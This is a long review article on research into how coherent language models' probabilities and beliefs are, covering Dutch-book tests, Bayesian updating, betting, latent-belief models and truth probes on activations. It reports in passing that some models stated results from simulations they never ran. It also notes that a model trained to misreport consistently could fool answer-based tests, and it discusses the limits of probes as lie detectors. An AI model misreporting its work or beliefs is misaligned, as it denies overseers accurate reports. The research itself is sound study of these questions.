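Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day. The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, and withheld the company's name. They split the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a fresh session, as if it came from a different user, and used the same instruction each time to identify the model as a forecaster. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed because it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across different roles.

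OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6. The model had to answer to four decimal places, so rounding could explain no more than 0.00005 of the profit on any stock-day. On an average stock-day, all 14 answers could be made coherent by changing each by at most about 0.2 percentage points, which is small for most purposes.

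Mistral Small 3.2, an open model from the French company Mistral, had an average profit of 0.1994, roughly a hundred times as large. A forecaster that answered 0.5 to every question would score 0.25. At Mistral Small's level, the probability a user gets depends at least as much on which of the 14 questions they ask as on the stock.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. All 15 models scored between 0.1966 and 0.2157. The range is narrow partly because tomorrow's return on an unnamed stock is very hard to predict. Over the 14 events, a forecaster who gave each of the four ranges an equal chance would score 0.2143 whatever the market did. The contrast between the hundredfold spread in coherence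 and the small spread in accuracy is therefore partly due to the choice of stock returns, and it could look quite different on a subject where the models differ more in knowledge.

The two rankings nevertheless agree closely (rank correlation 0.91), so models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Arbitrage profit separated the models better than Brier score did, with clear differences in 101 of the 105 possible pairs, compared with 32. Several models may have been trained on data from the test period, which could distort their accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the period began, which is one reason Andrews and Sarkar used it for all their further experiments.

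They first used the measure to test questions with richer logical connections. When they added questions about two stocks at once, such as whether stocks A and B would both fall in their top ranges, the profit rose by 0.0024, more than the total profit in the one-stock test. Adding questions can only raise the measure, so they also compared lists of equal length, each with four questions about the ranges of one stock and four about combinations of two. In the linked lists, the four combinations together covered one of the single-stock ranges exactly, so their probabilities had to add up to that range's probability. In the dispersed lists, the combinations belonged to different ranges. The linked lists gave a profit about 0.001 higher for two stocks, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison of two days. Some increase is unsurprising because the linked lists contain one more equation that a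 model can violate, but the increase does show that the model's separate answers don't satisfy that equation.

Irrelevant remarks did far more damage, raising the profit about tenfold in the worst cases. Andrews and Sarkar added a note from the user, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%". Most of the seven notes made the answers significantly less coherent. The largest increases came from a note of optimism about the stock and from one in which the user admits to knowing little about forecasting but has a gut feeling of around 70%. Even if a user's optimism is weak evidence that the stock will rise, it should lower the probability of a fall by as much as it raises the probability of a rise, so the answers would stay coherent. A gut feeling of 70% could pull the answers to both questions towards 0.7, so that together they exceed 1.

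Relevant information didn't reliably help either. Giving the model a count of how many past returns fell in each range made its forecasts more coherent, but telling it to do the counting itself made them much less coherent. Adding a news headline about the company also greatly increased the sure profit.

### Fourteen questions in one session

GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence comes mostly from stable answers that are inconsistent with each other, rather than from random variation. Andrews and Sarkar asked the model each question five times in separate sessions, and it gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. Averaging the repeats therefore improved coherence only modestly.

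The incoherence almost disappeared when all 14 questions went into one prompt, and what remained was about the size that rounding would produce. Putting an event and its opposite in the same prompt also reduced the incoherence, while pairing mostly unrelated events increased it. The improvement seems to come from seeing related questions together rather than from answering more questions at once.

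*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found a similar effect with three other models and questions about politics, economics and culture. One question asked whether a forthcoming Spider-Man film would score 95% or higher on Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects reviews. A model that gives this a probability of 0.3 cannot coherently give less than 0.3 to a score of 90% or higher. Filbry and colleagues tested 30 scenarios for this rule and two others, which require the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives to add up to 1 and two descriptions of one event to get the same probability. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

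Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability but have no persistent representation shared across separate conversations. The first claim seems right. The second is harder to establish, because a model can produce a coherent list of answers that don't express any prior view. If it writes 0.4 for a rise, it can subtract to get 0.6 for the opposite, and it would have got 0.3 just as easily after writing 0.7. The people in Sommer and Lombrozo's experiment, who revised their answers about whales after seeing them side by side, were also making their answers consistent with each other.

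Someone who wants a forecast to act on should ask all the related questions together. The consistent answers this produces show less about what the model would tell other users, since those users will mostly ask one question at a time and get answers that contradict each other.

### Testing the rules one at a time

Before researchers computed the best possible Dutch book, they tested single rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of A and B must have the same sum as the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B". Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke such rules, with systematic deviations similar to people's. The models' answers to a repeated question also varied most for events of moderate probability and least near 0 and 1, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths proposed that the same theory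 might explain both patterns, by analogy with the Bayesian Sampler, an account of human judgement.

In September 2026, Li, He and Li ran a more detailed test of this kind in *Beyond Calibration*. They took 160 short texts, each of which had to fall under exactly one of three labels, and asked ten questions about each text, including whether a given label applies, whether it doesn't, and whether one of the other two does. They worded the negative question as "Is it true that the label is not X?" to avoid the ambiguity of "not" that spoiled many of the yes-or-no counts.

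Li and colleagues compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen, the average difference was 0.293 when they used the probability it gave to "yes" as its next token, and 0.122 when they asked it to write a probability.

Qwen's two sets of numbers also erred in opposite directions. Judged by its token probabilities, the model rejected both the label and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs and accepted both in 4. Judged by its written probabilities, it rejected both in 10 pairs and accepted both in 47. The weights and questions were the same, so someone who saw only one set would misjudge which way the model leans. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that part of the incoherence comes from the method of reading the probabilities.

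A model that satisfies one rule of probability may still break another. Jev did fairly well on negation, but its separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. It gives slightly too much probability to any single label, and the excess is small for a pair but larger when three are added. Putting all ten questions in one request made no difference to Jev. Its negation errors stayed at 0.064, and its answers changed no more than they did when Li and colleagues repeated a request. Jev's developer has not published its design, but the answers in one request probably don't influence each other as they do when a language model writes them one after another. If so, asking questions together helps only if the model can use its earlier answers, or at least consider the questions jointly.

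The most recent models can be nearly coherent even across separate sessions. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability. Suppose a claim comes from a news source that may be careful or careless. A model might put the probability that the source is careful at 0.6, and the probability that the claim is true at 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. It should then give the claim itself 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate session, with the same records in every prompt, and compared the direct answer with the calculated one. (The numbers here are invented.)

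OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. On a scale that gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1, the least coherent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, missed by about 4.5 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. Longer reasoning didn't explain the differences. The two best models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three of the less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200.

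Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate instability from settled incoherence. Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average error. GLM's errors mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the error. Gemini's errors tended to persist across wordings, so asking again would not help.

Potash's results look much better than those Filbry and colleagues got with separate conversations, probably more because of the task than the age of the models. His prompts contained all the evidence. When they also stated every probability, the seven models were almost perfectly coherent on the artificial problems. With a question about a future film, the model has to draw its starting estimate from its weights in each session, and small differences in the question can change that estimate.

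In every model he tested, greater incoherence tended to come with larger errors in estimating the true probability, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is automatic, because if two estimates of one number are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Someone who doesn't know the true probability can still use a large gap as a warning that at least one estimate is badly off, but the gap doesn't show which. The worse estimate was usually the direct answer for Gemini and the calculated one for Haiku.

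### Updating on evidence

A model's probabilities can be coherent at every moment and still change incorrectly when it receives new information. Bayes' rule gives the correct change. Suppose a model assigns a 0.3 probability to a patient having diabetes, and is then given a test result to which it assigns a probability of 0.4 if the patient has diabetes and 0.2 if not. Its new probability of diabetes should be (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.46.

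Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested this with real medical records. They showed each of seven models some of a patient's measurements and took its probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest in the same conversation and took the probability again. They also took the model's estimates of how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and calculated what its second answer should have been. The squared difference between the actual and calculated second answers averaged 0.06 for the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 24 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the gap was about 50 points. In every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis worse than the first.

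The models in this test had to answer with a single character, T or F, so they could not reason first. Pal and colleagues read the probability from the model's weighting of the two. Filbry and colleagues tested the same skill with and without reasoning, using an invented world of protein types in which the prompt states every probability needed. Without reasoning, the models soon fell well short of a perfect Bayesian calculator and ended with over 30 percentage points less probability on the true protein type. With reasoning, recent models came very close to the exact answer. In a harder version with no exact formula, models identified simulation as the method needed but reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a real simulation and matched the perfect calculator.

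*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also reports that larger and more capable models update more consistently with Bayes' rule, even before the further training that turns them into assistants. However, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing repeated games against an opponent updated in a roughly Bayesian way at first, but less so as the game went on. Models probably update best when they make a single update in a short prompt.

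It isn't obvious that a model should follow Bayes' rule exactly. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates and others followed a learned heuristic, which often did better on the task. If a model misjudges how common a test result is among diabetics, an exact calculation carries the mistake into the answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are wrong in places. In the diabetes test, however, the calculated probabilities were the better predictors for six of the seven models. Correcting a model's answer by Bayes' rule will make it more coherent but may make it less accurate.

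Pal and colleagues also tested how models respond when challenged without evidence. They asked a question, recorded the model's confidence, and replied with a challenge such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". A sensible respondent gives up its doubtful answers more readily than its confident ones. They scored models from 1, for following this pattern perfectly, to −1, for doing the reverse. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, where it almost always gave up its more confident answers more readily.

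### Bets against stated probabilities

The Dutch books above are hypothetical, but Pal and colleagues asked models to bet on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They first obtained a model's probability for an event, then showed it the market's probability and asked it to place the best bet it could, given its own beliefs and a limited sum. A model that gives an event 60% when the market gives it 50% should bet that it will happen.

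The models often bet the other way. No model in any version of the test bet on the right side more than 79% of the time, and several, including the GPT models, bet on the wrong side in most cases. When the goal put more weight on avoiding large losses, most of the models ended up further from the best bet than a player who never bets. Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so the arithmetic of betting was not the main obstacle. A model might reasonably defer to the market after seeing its price, but deference alone doesn't explain the result, because a model that moves from 60% halfway towards the market's 50% should make a smaller bet on the same side.

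These were models from 2024 and 2025, and the conflict seems to be shrinking. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found mismatches between stated probabilities and bets to be much rarer in the most capable models. An example of a mismatch is a model giving an event a 60% probability and then refusing a bet on it at 2 to 1, which would win 0.80 on average for every 1 staked.

It is an open question whether a weaker model's stated probabilities or its bets better predict what it will do next. Pal and colleagues ran their betting test with two different goals, and the direction of a model's bets under one goal closely matched the direction under the other (a correlation of about 85 to 90%). An observer could therefore predict one of these models' bets fairly well from its other bets, but often not from the probability it had just stated.

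## Predicting unseen answers from an inferred belief

An observer can treat a model's stated probabilities, bets and plain decisions as imperfect signs of one hidden quantity, then check whether that quantity predicts answers they haven't yet seen. Alex Smolin, an economist, and Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist, developed this test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the September 2026 paper that found mismatches between probabilities and bets to be much rarer in the most capable models. They reason that if one number per case predicts a model's answers to many differently worded questions, it is useful to describe the model as having a belief about that case.

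### One hidden number per case

When a model answers questions about a patient who may have chronic kidney disease, Smolin and Wilder assume that whatever the answers have in common comes from one number, z, between 0 and 1. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease. Because z is latent, meaning that it can't be observed, they estimate it from the answers.

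When a prompt requests a probability, the answer falls somewhere around z, following a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

The answers average z and stay closer to it when φ is larger. With z at 0.2 and φ at 24, their standard deviation is 0.08. This formula also sets the scale of z, because decisions alone would show only how patients rank.

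When a prompt requests a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient, the chance of a "yes" rises with z:

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β · ln[z / (1 − z)], with β > 0

Here β sets how sharply the decision depends on z, and α moves the point at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If that point is z = 0.2 and β is 2, the model recommends screening 16% of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.2, and 94% of the time when z is 0.5. A larger β would bring the model closer to a strict rule of screening everyone above 0.2. Each question has its own α and β, and answers on a five-step scale follow a similar formula.

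Smolin and Wilder estimate these curves from about 64% of the cases and use another 16% to decide when to stop fitting. For each remaining case, they estimate z from some of the model's answers and predict the others. Suppose a model agrees to screen a patient when told to act if the probability of disease is at least 5% or 10%, but declines when the threshold is 20% or 33%. Its z for this patient is probably between 0.1 and 0.2. An observer would expect it to choose "somewhat unlikely" on a scale of likelihood, and to accept a bet on the disease at 9 to 1 but decline one at 4 to 1.

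The condition that β is positive is important because, with no restriction on the curves, one number can encode any pattern of behaviour. An observer could write a model's yes-or-no answers as the binary digits of z and read them all back. Testing on unseen answers would expose this trick if the model answered at random, but not if its answers followed a regular, senseless pattern. A model might recommend screening when its other answers point to a risk of 10% or 60%, but not when they point to 30%. An observer could learn to predict these decisions well, but it would be odd to explain them by a belief about the risk. Wilder argues on his blog that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences, so describing it in terms of belief is useful only if we compare it with what a rational agent would believe and do. The comparison here requires only that a higher z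 make the relevant answers more likely, even if the decisions are noisy and z is wrong.

### Patients, werewolves and survey experiments

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey. In the second, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a given player is one. In the third, it reads a description of a social science survey experiment and judges whether one version of the survey would produce a higher average response than another.

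Each case has sixteen prompts. Three ask how likely the event is, and the model answers with a number, a point on a five-step scale or one of five ranges. One asks for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve give the model a rule for deciding, in three framings with four settings each. At one setting, the first framing tells the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 33%, the second says that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one, and the third offers a bet that gains 2 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not. Under all three, the best average result comes from acting when the probability is above a third. The other settings correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

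The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. Smolin and Wilder predicted all thirteen decisions from the three likelihood answers, then the likelihood answers from the decisions. To score the predictions, they took pairs of cases that the model answered differently and counted how often the predictions put the two in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variance in the models' answers. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. A model that answered "yes" to everything would get no credit, because none of its answers would differ.

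One hidden number per case seems to be enough to predict the unseen answers. Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second number and, separately, using more flexible curves that still had to rise with z, but neither noticeably improved the predictions. If the models' decisions had depended on something besides the likelihood of the event, such as a separate reluctance, varying from patient to patient, to recommend tests, the second number should have helped.

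They also tested predictions for kinds of question that the fitted curves had never covered. For this they used one curve for all framings and measured z against τ, the threshold that the instruction implies:

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β · (ln[z / (1 − z)] − ln[τ / (1 − τ)])

The researchers fitted this curve on two framings and predicted decisions in the third, did the same with domains, and then held out a framing and a domain together. For the most capable models, the ordering scores stayed close to 1 and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variance. An observer who had seen one of these models decide about patients with stated thresholds could therefore predict fairly well which bets it would take about werewolves. The predictions were much less accurate for the weaker models, so an observer would need examples of each kind of question before relying on them. These held-out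 tests are stronger evidence than the main result, because a curve fitted separately to each question could pick up habits that have little to do with belief.

### Stated probabilities as summaries

Asking a model sixteen questions about every patient would be impractical, so an observer might ask for just one probability instead. For the best models in Smolin and Wilder's test, that answer alone had more than 90% of the predictive power (measured above chance) of all the other answers together, but the share was lower for weaker models.

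Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, had earlier applied a stricter test to stated probabilities. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate session, they asked for a diagnosis, which the model could decline to give. The test makes no assumption about which mistakes a model treats as worse. If the stated probability is the model's belief, it should include all the information about the patient's condition that affects the decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 turn out to have it, compared with 10 of the other 60, the decisions reflect information that is missing from the stated probability.

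Yamin and colleagues found missing information of this kind in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset (they tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning). The amount was often small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by 15% on average for Llama and by 5 or 6% for the other models. The stated probabilities did better on a requirement much like the positive β, that decisions shift steadily in one direction as the probability rises. The results clearly met this requirement in nine combinations, were compatible with it in six, and violated it in one.

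Stated probabilities would probably miss some information even if the models had perfectly stable beliefs. When Yamin and colleagues repeated a prompt, the stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If each stated number is a rough reading of one steady belief, a decision made in another session is a second reading, and two readings predict the patient's condition better than one. Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem by pooling all the answers into z. After controlling for z, they found only a small remaining link between decisions and outcomes for capable models, although z includes the decision being tested, which makes this result easier to get. The two papers therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. A capable model's stated probability is a good but imperfect measure of something that its other answers also reflect.

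Yamin and colleagues also prove that if an observer sees only answers and the stated probabilities meet both requirements, some roughly rational agent who really held those probabilities as beliefs could have produced the same data. They describe passing the tests as closer to failing to refute the stated belief than to proving that the model holds it.

### Thresholds that move with the wording

The fitted curves also show the value of z at which a model switches from "no" to "yes". A model that followed its instructions exactly would switch at a third in all three of the equivalent framings above. GPT-5.6 Terra came closer to this than the less capable Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, the other two models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder show in detail. Weaker models' switching points varied with the framing and were often higher for bets than for the equivalent decisions.

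A moving threshold can explain why a model gives an event a 60% chance and then refuses a bet on it at 2 to 1. If the model's threshold for such bets is 0.7, it will refuse when it gives the event a 0.6 chance and accept at 0.8, and an observer who has learned the threshold can predict both answers. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a cautious person may also want better odds before betting. They suggest that the weaker models have degrees of belief about the cases but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities, so the scale can change from one kind of question to another.

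A model's belief may also change between questions, but the fit uses one z for all sixteen questions in a case. If mentioning a bet made a model less confident that the patient is ill, the fit would record a higher threshold for bets. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, separate the two explanations by asking for a probability twice, once with the evidence alone and once alongside a decision with stated payoffs. The evidence is the same both times, so the probability should be too. The six small models they tested, the largest with 12 billion weights, changed their probabilities once payoffs appeared. The models also chose actions that didn't follow from the probabilities they had just given. For small models, then, a threshold shift in Smolin and Wilder's fit could partly reflect a change in belief.

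### Weights, sessions and personas

Most prompts in the main test told the model to reason before answering, so the answers about one patient came from many different reasoning texts. One z predicts these answers well, which suggests that they depend largely on the weights and the patient's profile, the only things the sessions share. But reasoning involves chance, so two sessions with the same profile can reach different conclusions.

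Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probability varies with the reasoning that precedes it, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had the model reason about the event's likelihood five times without asking for a number. They then continued each reasoning text five times with a request for a probability. About half of the variance in the stated probabilities for a case was between reasoning texts, and the rest was among answers that followed the same text.

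The figure of one half covers only the variation within one case, not the differences between a patient at obvious risk and one at hardly any. If a model's answers about one patient only ranged from 0.10 to 0.14, half of the variance would be a trivial amount. The agreement within a branch may also come partly from the model repeating a conclusion already in the text, such as "this player seems quite suspicious".

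Smolin and Wilder generated 20 reasoning texts per case and asked the model all sixteen questions after each one. They then predicted some answers from others, which the model had given either after the same reasoning text or after a different one about the same case. Answers given after a different text still predicted the others better than chance, but answers given after the same text were usually more accurate predictors, sometimes by a lot. Smolin and Wilder conclude that sessions with the same weights tend to have similar beliefs, but that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish one session's beliefs from the model's.

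Their conclusion fits the practical case for pooling answers from many sessions. Someone predicting what a model will tell the next user should ask in many fresh sessions and look at the spread of answers as well as the average, but someone already in a long conversation should ask again there.

There are other candidates besides the model and the session. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, start from evidence that a model's current persona, such as its usual assistant character, corresponds to a region of its internal activity. They describe a conversation in which the activity drifts from the assistant's region to that of a character called Aura. On one view they consider, each stretch of a conversation with a single persona has its own mind, so this conversation had two. On another, the mind is the set of mechanisms in the model that produce a persona, so the same mind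 is present wherever that persona appears. They argue that both views deserve to be taken as seriously as the view that a conversation has one mind, and don't choose between them.

These views attribute contradictions to different holders of belief. If the mechanisms behind the assistant persona hold the beliefs, then two ordinary sessions that disagree about codeine express one inconsistent mind. The branching experiment can't decide between the views, because it varied the reasoning and not the persona. A version that varied the persona could at least measure how well one character's answers predict another's. Wilder notes that if the personas were very different, the model could be described either as a platform that simulates several agents with different beliefs or as one agent that holds beliefs underneath all its personas. On the second description, the disagreements could count as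 evidence that the agent is incoherent.

### Ordered answers that don't add up

The high prediction scores seem to conflict with the betting tests, in which every model Andrews and Sarkar tried gave incoherent probabilities on average. Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, so model strength doesn't fully explain the conflict. The invented figures below show how both results can be right.

| Patient | Stated probability of disease | Stated probability of no disease | Sum | Sure profit per unit staked |
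|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 0.075 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.100 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 0.075 |

A bettor can profit from every row by selling half a ticket on each outcome. But the answers also follow a single quantity exactly. The stated probability of disease rises from A to C while the stated probability of no disease falls, and an observer who knew one of a patient's probabilities could predict the other almost perfectly. The arbitrage profit depends on the sum of the stated probabilities, while an ordering score depends only on how the cases rank.

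Smolin and Wilder's test couldn't have detected this kind of error, because only one of its sixteen prompts asks for a numerical probability and none asks for the probability that the patient is healthy. Each of the other questions has its own curve, which can absorb any change of scale. Repeated errors are also predictable. GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence came mostly from stable answers, so an observer could learn its errors along with the rest of its behaviour.

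The difference between order and arithmetic doesn't explain everything. Filbry and colleagues tested one rule that concerns only order, the rule for nested events such as a film reaching each of two minimum scores, and models often broke that rule too when asked in separate conversations. But the test uses a chain of six events and counts a single pair in the wrong order as a failure. Neighbouring events in the chain can have nearly equal probabilities, so a small variation in the model's answers is enough to reverse them. Smolin and Wilder compared different patients, whose risks can differ widely, and averaged over many pairs. A model can therefore rank patients well while often misordering events with similar probabilities.

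Yamin and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same models. They compared the models' probabilities with their diagnoses and, much as Potash did, tested the law of total probability by supplying one more fact about each patient. The models' violations of that law were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true rates, and doing well on the first test didn't guarantee doing well on the second. The researchers argue that an agent can sincerely act on beliefs that break the rules of probability. A capable model's probabilities are therefore more trustworthy for ranking patients by risk than for calculations that combine several of them.

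### Other reasons for a good prediction

A high prediction score doesn't show that the belief is true. Smolin and Wilder don't use patient outcomes in their fit, so a model that consistently rated the healthiest patients as the sickest could score as well as a good doctor. A high score also doesn't show that the belief is particular to the model. Any competent reader would give a higher risk of kidney disease to a 70-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure than to a healthy student, so part of z may reflect the strength of the evidence in the prompt.

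*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) provides a way to check this by predicting a model's behaviour from that of other models. The share of behaviour specific to one model ranged from about 4% on tests of capability, where models largely struggle with the same subjects, to about 97% on tests of how agents act across different situations. Models can share a belief, just as most people believe that Paris is in France. But if another model's answers predicted the decisions just as well, the score would be little evidence of what sets this model apart. The paper also found that frontier models are better than smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants behave in general but no better at identifying their own tendencies. An observer will probably learn more about a model's decisions by asking it how likely the disease is than by asking it what it would decide.

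The test also covers a narrow range of questions. In every case the prompt supplies the particulars, and all sixteen questions concern one unknown with two possible answers. The codeine answers came from separate questions about different facts, with no evidence in the prompt. A model could score highly on each of those facts separately, so that all three answers were predictable, and still give answers that are inconsistent with one another.

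Finally, the test can't distinguish a belief from a consistent misreport. Suppose training had taught a model to understate the risk of a disease in every probability, decision and bet. The sixteen answers would agree with each other, and z would settle at the understated value. Researchers who study deception therefore can't rely on answers alone to learn what such a model believes.

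## Evidence from inside the network

A model's answers may conflict because it has no settled view, or because something goes wrong between a settled view and the text it writes. Researchers can rarely tell which from the answers alone. If they have the model's weights, they can also examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and test whether these differ between true and false statements. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether codeine can cause dependence, but in the same session its activations for "codeine can cause dependence" match those for true statements. The contradiction is then in the model's answers and not in what it represents.

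### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, partly with information from earlier tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. The list for the last token of a statement can contain information from every word before it, so researchers usually examine that list.

A probe is a small, separate classifier that receives these numbers and never the text. Researchers run statements that they know to be true or false through the model, record the numbers at one layer, and adjust the probe until it separates the two groups. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a simple and common kind:

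P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the list of activations for a statement, μ is the average list over the training statements, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w. Each list can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and w as a direction in that space. The probe gives a higher probability to statements that lie further along w, which researchers call a truth direction.

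### The trouble with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained early probes on 6,084 statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for Meta's LLaMA 30B. The rebuilt probes were 69% to 97% accurate, depending on the subject and layer.

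They then tried negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On scientific facts, the probes' accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, worse than guessing. They trained new probes on more data, including the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies, but these reached only 53–60% accuracy.

Negation is a hard test because it reverses the truth of a statement while changing few of its words. A probe that has learned only that "Paris" and "France" go together will do well on affirmative statements, but it will give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same value. A probe that ignored "not" and was right on 83% of affirmative statements would be right on about 17% of their negations. The probes did better than that, so they hadn't ignored the word, but they weren't detecting truth either. This failure of the probes doesn't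 show that the model itself misunderstands "not".

Adding negations to the training data stops a probe from relying on one feature that merely correlates with truth, but others remain. Researchers can only train on statements whose truth they know, which tend to be widely believed and found in textbooks. A probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would pass every test on such data. Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that even an accurate probe may not detect what the model believes. They imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by predicting the opposite of whatever an always-wrong uncle says. The forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't what he believes.

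### Searching without labels

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without telling them which statements were true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses pairs made of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. It looks for a probe p that gives the two opposite values, by making this quantity as small as possible on average:

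(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises values that don't add up to 1. The second penalises values near 0.5, since a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by giving 0.5 to everything. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 incur a penalty of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 incur only 0.0001, so training pushes the probe towards 0 or 1 however unsure the model may be. The probe's values therefore can't serve as degrees of belief.

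Burns and colleagues reported that their method was often more than 80% accurate, slightly better than the models' answers when asked directly whether the statements were true. This suggested that models sometimes represent a statement as true and still answer that it is false. But accuracy was only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one model they tested with the design that chatbots such as ChatGPT use.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple statements and their negations, it satisfied the formula almost perfectly but was right only 50% to 57% of the time. The minimum is 50% because the method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", and researchers choose the better labelling afterwards. The probe was detecting the word "not". At one layer, it gave affirmative statements an average of 0.99 and negated ones 0.012, although only about half of each were true.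 Levinstein and Herrmann had rescaled the activations to hide this cue, as Burns and colleagues did, but it didn't work.

Even with a better way of hiding "not", coherence can't pick out truth. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, is exactly 1, so "true and commonly believed" passes the test as well as "true" does. The method also selects a direction because a statement and its negation get opposite values there, so finding those opposite values is no evidence that the model's view is consistent.

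### Layers, questions and context

Later researchers returned to labelled data and chose it more carefully. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple, unambiguous statements and found that a straight line through the activations could separate true from false. But the direction separating them could differ between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various types of statement without having a single feature for truth. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) proposed two truth directions, one that reverses when a sentence contains "not" and one that doesn't.

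Poulis and colleagues found that the answer depends on the layer. They trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". Like Smolin and Wilder, they used an ordering score, which here is how often a true sentence ranks above a false one. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, putting nearly every pair in the wrong order. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both kinds.

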